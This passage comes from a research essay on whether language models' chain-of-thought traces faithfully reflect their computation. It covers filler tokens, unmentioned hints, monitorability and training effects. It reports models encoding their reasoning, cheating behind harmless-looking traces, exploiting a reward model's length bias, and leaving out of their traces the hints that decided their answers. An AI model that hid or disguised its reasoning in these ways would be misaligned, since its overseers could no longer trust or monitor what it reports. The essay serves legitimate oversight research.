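| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

A model that always answered 0 would score about 15%, because a single zero in a chain of multiplications makes the result zero. Beyond the training range, the swapped model therefore did little better than that.

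Within that range, the swapped model answered 82% of problems correctly, although every trace it wrote belonged to a different problem. Puduppully and colleagues conclude that a trace can play no part in producing the answer. The model without traces scored even higher, so the 82% probably reflects what such a small model can work out without using a trace. Most of the problems in the average were also short. The swapped model solved nearly all problems with up to four operations, 82% of those with seven, 30% of those with eleven and 20% of those with fifteen.

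None of the models with shuffled traces produced a valid trace, yet the one with 30% of sentences shuffled solved three times as many 15-operation problems as the model without traces. Its text helped it solve problems even though a reader could not have followed all of it. But only the opening steps were shuffled, and the rest was ordinary text. The model without traces could do about five operations silently, so a model with shuffled traces may have computed the opening steps silently and worked through the others in writing.

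The model trained on valid traces wrote invalid ones more often as problems grew longer.

| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 21 | 3,185 | 397 | 12.5% |
| 22 | 2,776 | 595 | 21.4% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, just over half of the 750 invalid traces contained no error that a reader could find without going back to the problem. This shows that a trace can look orderly and still be invalid, but it is weaker evidence that the model got its answers by some route other than the trace. In 377 of the 750, a step used the wrong inputs. In 353 of those, the written numbers still led to the right answer, because the step gave the right value anyway or a later multiplication by zero erased the error. Most mistakes that weren't cancelled in this way would have produced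 a wrong answer, which would have excluded the trace from the count. Another 352 traces did not fit the expected format and are harder to interpret.

Validity also remained a good predictor of correctness. In the published counts for 23 operations, 94% of valid traces and 32% of invalid ones came with a right answer, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.81. Puduppully and colleagues note that they measured validity, not faithfulness, and that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model.

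### Earlier work on swapped traces and filler tokens

The idea of training models on the wrong traces came from experiments with mazes. According to Puduppully and colleagues, Valmeekam and colleagues found that models trained on traces from unrelated mazes kept much of the benefit of valid traces, and sometimes did best on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that their own models trained on swapped traces failed on harder problems because those problems need more steps in sequence, whereas the unfamiliar mazes only had a different layout.

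A more extreme test replaces the trace with filler, such as a row of dots. Lanham and colleagues (2023) found that commercial models did not benefit from dots in place of a chain of thought. Pfau and colleagues (2024) showed that small models could learn to use filler, but only with special training and on tasks that split into parallel parts. Newer models can use filler without such training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites a result by Greenblatt in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts.

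Brauer and colleagues then looked inside two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%. They examined the model's hidden states at the filler dots with the logit lens, which converts a hidden state from any layer into the tokens the model would predict from it. These tokens included the intermediate values of the calculation.

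The researchers also tested whether the answer depended on those values. A model processes later tokens using numbers it has stored for earlier ones, so they copied the numbers stored at the dots in one problem into another. In 409 pairs of equation problems, this changed the answer 35% of the time. In 6% of cases, the model gave the answer that followed from the other problem's intermediate value. The dots were identical in both problems, so this information could not have come from their text.

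Filler can improve a model's performance without hidden reasoning about the problem. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models and found gains from filler of up to 13 percentage points. In one multiplication experiment, the gain persisted even when the filler had no access to the question. Something other than work on that question must have caused it, perhaps a change in how the model distributes its attention.

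### Hints that models use but do not mention

Experiments with filler show that computation can happen without text describing it. Hint experiments test whether the text can leave out something that decided the answer. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a hint towards an option the model didn't choose, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and that influence should arguably appear in a faithful trace.

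In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested whether reasoning models mention the hints they rely on. According to Brauer and colleagues, the models often did so less than 20% of the time, though the rate was substantially higher in some settings. The rate also depends heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. It also cites a comparison, limited to one type of hint, in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones.

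*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might draw the model's attention to an option that it then chooses on its merits, in which case the written argument is incomplete but not false. Searching for the hint's words can also overstate the hint's influence, since a trace may mention a hint that had no effect. Low rates of acknowledgement therefore show that traces omit causes, but the steps in a trace may still have contributed to the answer.

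The omission still matters for trace features. If a model takes its answer from the hint and then writes a derivation and a check to go with it, a labeller would mark those sentences Analyze, Implement and Verify, just as if the model had worked the answer out.

Baherwani and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues in which, even without a hint, the final answer could be decoded from a model's activations far earlier than a monitor reading the trace could detect it. Hidden-state probes also detect information about correctness early. But the model may still be able to change an answer it already represents, so early decoding alone doesn't show that later checks in the trace have no effect.

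### The case that long traces do necessary work

The strongest reason to take traces seriously comes from how reasoning models are built. Nearly all are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Results move up the stack and across to later tokens, but only a written token carries information from the top back to the bottom. So a calculation with more sequential steps than the stack allows must pass through the text at some point, as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*.

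The iGSM results fit this well. At 15 operations, the model with valid traces solved 99% of problems and the model without traces solved 25%. Brauer and colleagues also had DeepSeek V3 write out its steps for the systems of equations. Each intermediate value appeared inside the model just before the position where the model wrote it. When dots replaced the written steps, the same values were spread across the dots. The written steps therefore seem to have been a fair record of when the model computed each value.

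Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, measured how much each part of a trace contributes. They cut a trace at many points, generated 128 continuations from each and recorded the share that reached the right answer, which they call the potential. If the potential rises across a passage, for example from 20% to 70%, the passage contained something the model often fails to produce by itself. If it doesn't change, the passage was routine, though perhaps still necessary, such as a long multiplication that the model always gets right.

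On AIME 2024, potential often jumped within a few tokens, sometimes at a recognisable insight and sometimes at a step that looks trivial. It fell sharply when a model went off on a tangent. In 20% of correct traces from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model without reasoning training, potential stayed near zero until the end because the model had guessed the answer instead of deriving it from the working it had written. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, had no such traces.

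Bachmann and colleagues also gave weaker models the opening of a stronger model's trace. As little as 20% of the trace let them solve problems they had previously failed, even when the two models were quite different, such as GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-0.6B. The weaker models received none of the stronger model's internal states, so the text itself must have contained something useful.

The architectural argument applies only to tasks that are too long for silent computation, and models can do increasingly long tasks silently. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured how long people typically need for tasks that a model gets right half the time without writing any reasoning. This time was about three minutes for GPT-5.5, and for frontier models it had doubled roughly every year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*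 gives a rough figure of 15 to 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, which is uncertain because the model solved nearly everything in the test suite.

Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, that models are better at reasoning without a trace when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning that it predicts text more accurately. Some architecture changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can make a model better at controlling what its trace contains. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect traces to become less informative for monitoring as models improve. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, reaches the same conclusion about perplexity from a wider collection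 of evidence.

School word problems take most people a few minutes at most, so the newest models can probably solve many of them without writing out their reasoning. On such problems a long trace may be optional, and a high share of verification in it is weak evidence of what the model needed to do. On research problems that occupy people for weeks, the model almost certainly needs its text, although that text could still mislead a reader.

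### How training shapes the markers

A model can pick up the appearance of a reasoning style from its training data. Earlier researchers noticed that their models computed only the quantities an iGSM question required, and took this as a sign of planning. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem. At 15 operations, only 40% of its traces were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the model trained on minimal traces.

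They then changed only the question at the end of a problem. The model trained on minimal traces sometimes computed quantities that only the original question required. In problems with many irrelevant quantities, the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. So part of what looked like planning was a habit of working towards the quantity that training questions always asked about. But over 90% of these correct traces had no unnecessary steps, which suggests that the model also selected steps to some extent.

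A model can also copy a style of reasoning without being in the situation that produced it. The small chemistry model of Aneesh and colleagues lost most of its backtracking phrases when it learned to imitate Kimi K3's traces, only 11% of which contained any. The researchers had asked Kimi K3 for concise traces in a fixed format and shown it the recorded product of each reaction, so it had little reason to backtrack. The small model learned to write in the same confident style even when it did not know the answer, and its accuracy after this training was 31%.

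Later stages of training the model on its own outputs raised accuracy to 43%, while the share of traces with a backtracking phrase rose only from 13% to 15%. The instruction to consider alternatives made such phrases more common but didn't improve accuracy. Accuracy or the frequency of these phrases can therefore change with little or no change in the other, though neither result directly shows what the model computed.

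The format of a model's training questions also affects its reasoning style. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The CoT Encyclopedia*, trained models on multiple-choice or free-form questions in different subjects. Reasoning style differed by less than 0.2 standard deviations between subjects, but by up to 1.5 between formats. Models trained on free-form questions wrote longer traces with frequent verification, and models trained on multiple choice were more concise. A difference between two models in the share of verification in their traces may therefore reflect the format of their training questions.

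Developers can also reward the trace itself. *open weight training practices and implications for cot* describes a developer of open models that trained traces heavily against a reward model, a network that scores text. The reward model had a hard-to-remove bias related to length, and the developer repeatedly found the model being trained exploiting it. Extra length in such a model's traces might be there because it earned a higher score during training.

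Rewards for short traces create the opposite problem. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) reports on models whose traces had become less useful for monitoring, including one trained to compress its traces. Monitoring improved after a further stage of training that rewarded traces for being informative about the model's own output. When a model trained to compress its traces writes fewer checks, it may be checking less, or checking just as much and writing less of it down, and token counts can't distinguish the two.

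Penalising particular words or thoughts is even riskier. Puduppully and colleagues cite experiments in which penalising specific strings led models to encode their reasoning, and penalising bad reasoning led them to cheat while writing harmless-looking traces. A model trained to avoid "alternatively" might still switch approach but use other words to do so, as the models in *SEAL* did.

### Hidden and summarised traces

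Outsiders can't count these markers for many of the strongest models. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed what three companies revealed of their models' reasoning in May 2026. OpenAI returned summaries and the number of reasoning tokens, but not the trace. Anthropic's interface could show the trace in full, summarise it or omit it, and some models, including Fable and Mythos, omitted it by default. Google displayed a thinking process in its developer console.

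A summarized trace has far fewer visible characters per billed token than a complete one. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* calculated this ratio for several companies' models. It was 3 to 3.4 for open models, as expected for complete text, and about 1 for Gemini models. For OpenAI's models and most of Anthropic's, it was about 0.3, which suggests that the visible text was roughly a tenth as long as the full trace. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the ten models in Feng and colleagues' comparison, had a ratio of 2.8, so its published traces were probably almost complete.

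Summarising a trace removes or distorts most features other than the token count. The trace about numbers divisible by neither 2 nor 5 had six matches on Feng and colleagues' phrase list. A summary of it might read: "I considered counting the numbers that fail, then counted by last digits and confirmed the result against a short list." This summary contains none of the six matching phrases and omits the abandoned list and the double-counting mistake. The closing check grows from 18% of the words in the trace to 40% of the words in the summary. A verification share computed from such text would mostly measure which parts of the trace the summarising model keeps.

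Outsiders also can't reliably check from a summary whether the reasoning in a hidden trace is valid, because the summariser may have left out or rewritten a false step. Studies of trace features therefore depend on open models, whose traces may differ because of how the models were trained. Company researchers can check whether the same patterns hold in the hidden traces, but outsiders can't repeat their analysis.

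### What one labelled passage can establish

In the trace about divisibility, the model first lists eight numbers up to 20 that pass. Later it states that 4 numbers in every ten pass, which makes 40 in all, and then writes, "Let me verify with the list. It has 8 numbers up to 20, and 4 in every ten also gives 8." This would count as verification under any of the labelling schemes. The table shows which claims a reader can establish from the text alone and which require an experiment on the model.

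| Statement | Can the text establish it? | Test on the model |
|---|---|---|
| The passage describes a check, and its numbers are right | Yes | None needed |
| The check covers the rule only up to 20, not the total of 40 | Yes | None needed |
| The model had not settled on 40 before the check | No | Force an immediate answer just before the passage, many times |
| The check made a right answer more likely | No | Compare continuations with the passage kept, deleted, and replaced by neutral text of equal length |
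| The model compared the two counts | No | Change one of the counts |
| A mismatch would have changed the answer | No | Plant an error that the check should expose |

The last two tests bear most directly on whether the model was verifying, and one experiment can cover both. Researchers would edit the trace so that the rule wrongly includes numbers ending in 5, which raises the count to 5 in every ten and the total to 50. The list would still contain eight numbers up to 20, but the faulty rule would predict ten. They would stop the original and edited traces right after "Let me verify with the list" and generate perhaps a hundred continuations of each. A model that verifies should usually report the mismatch and correct 50 to 40 in the edited trace, and leave the answer in the original unchanged. If the model reported agreement about equally often in both versions and answered 50 in the edited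 one, it would be writing the verification phrase out of habit.

The model might also detect the faulty rule by rereading it, without counting the list. A third version would guard against this by keeping the rule correct and removing 19 from the list. Then only a model that counts the list would write 7 and detect that an item is missing. If, in the version with the faulty rule, the model ignored the mismatch in its text but still answered 40, it must have detected the error through computation that the trace does not record. Transplanting stored numbers between runs, as Brauer and colleagues did with the dots, could then help to locate that computation.
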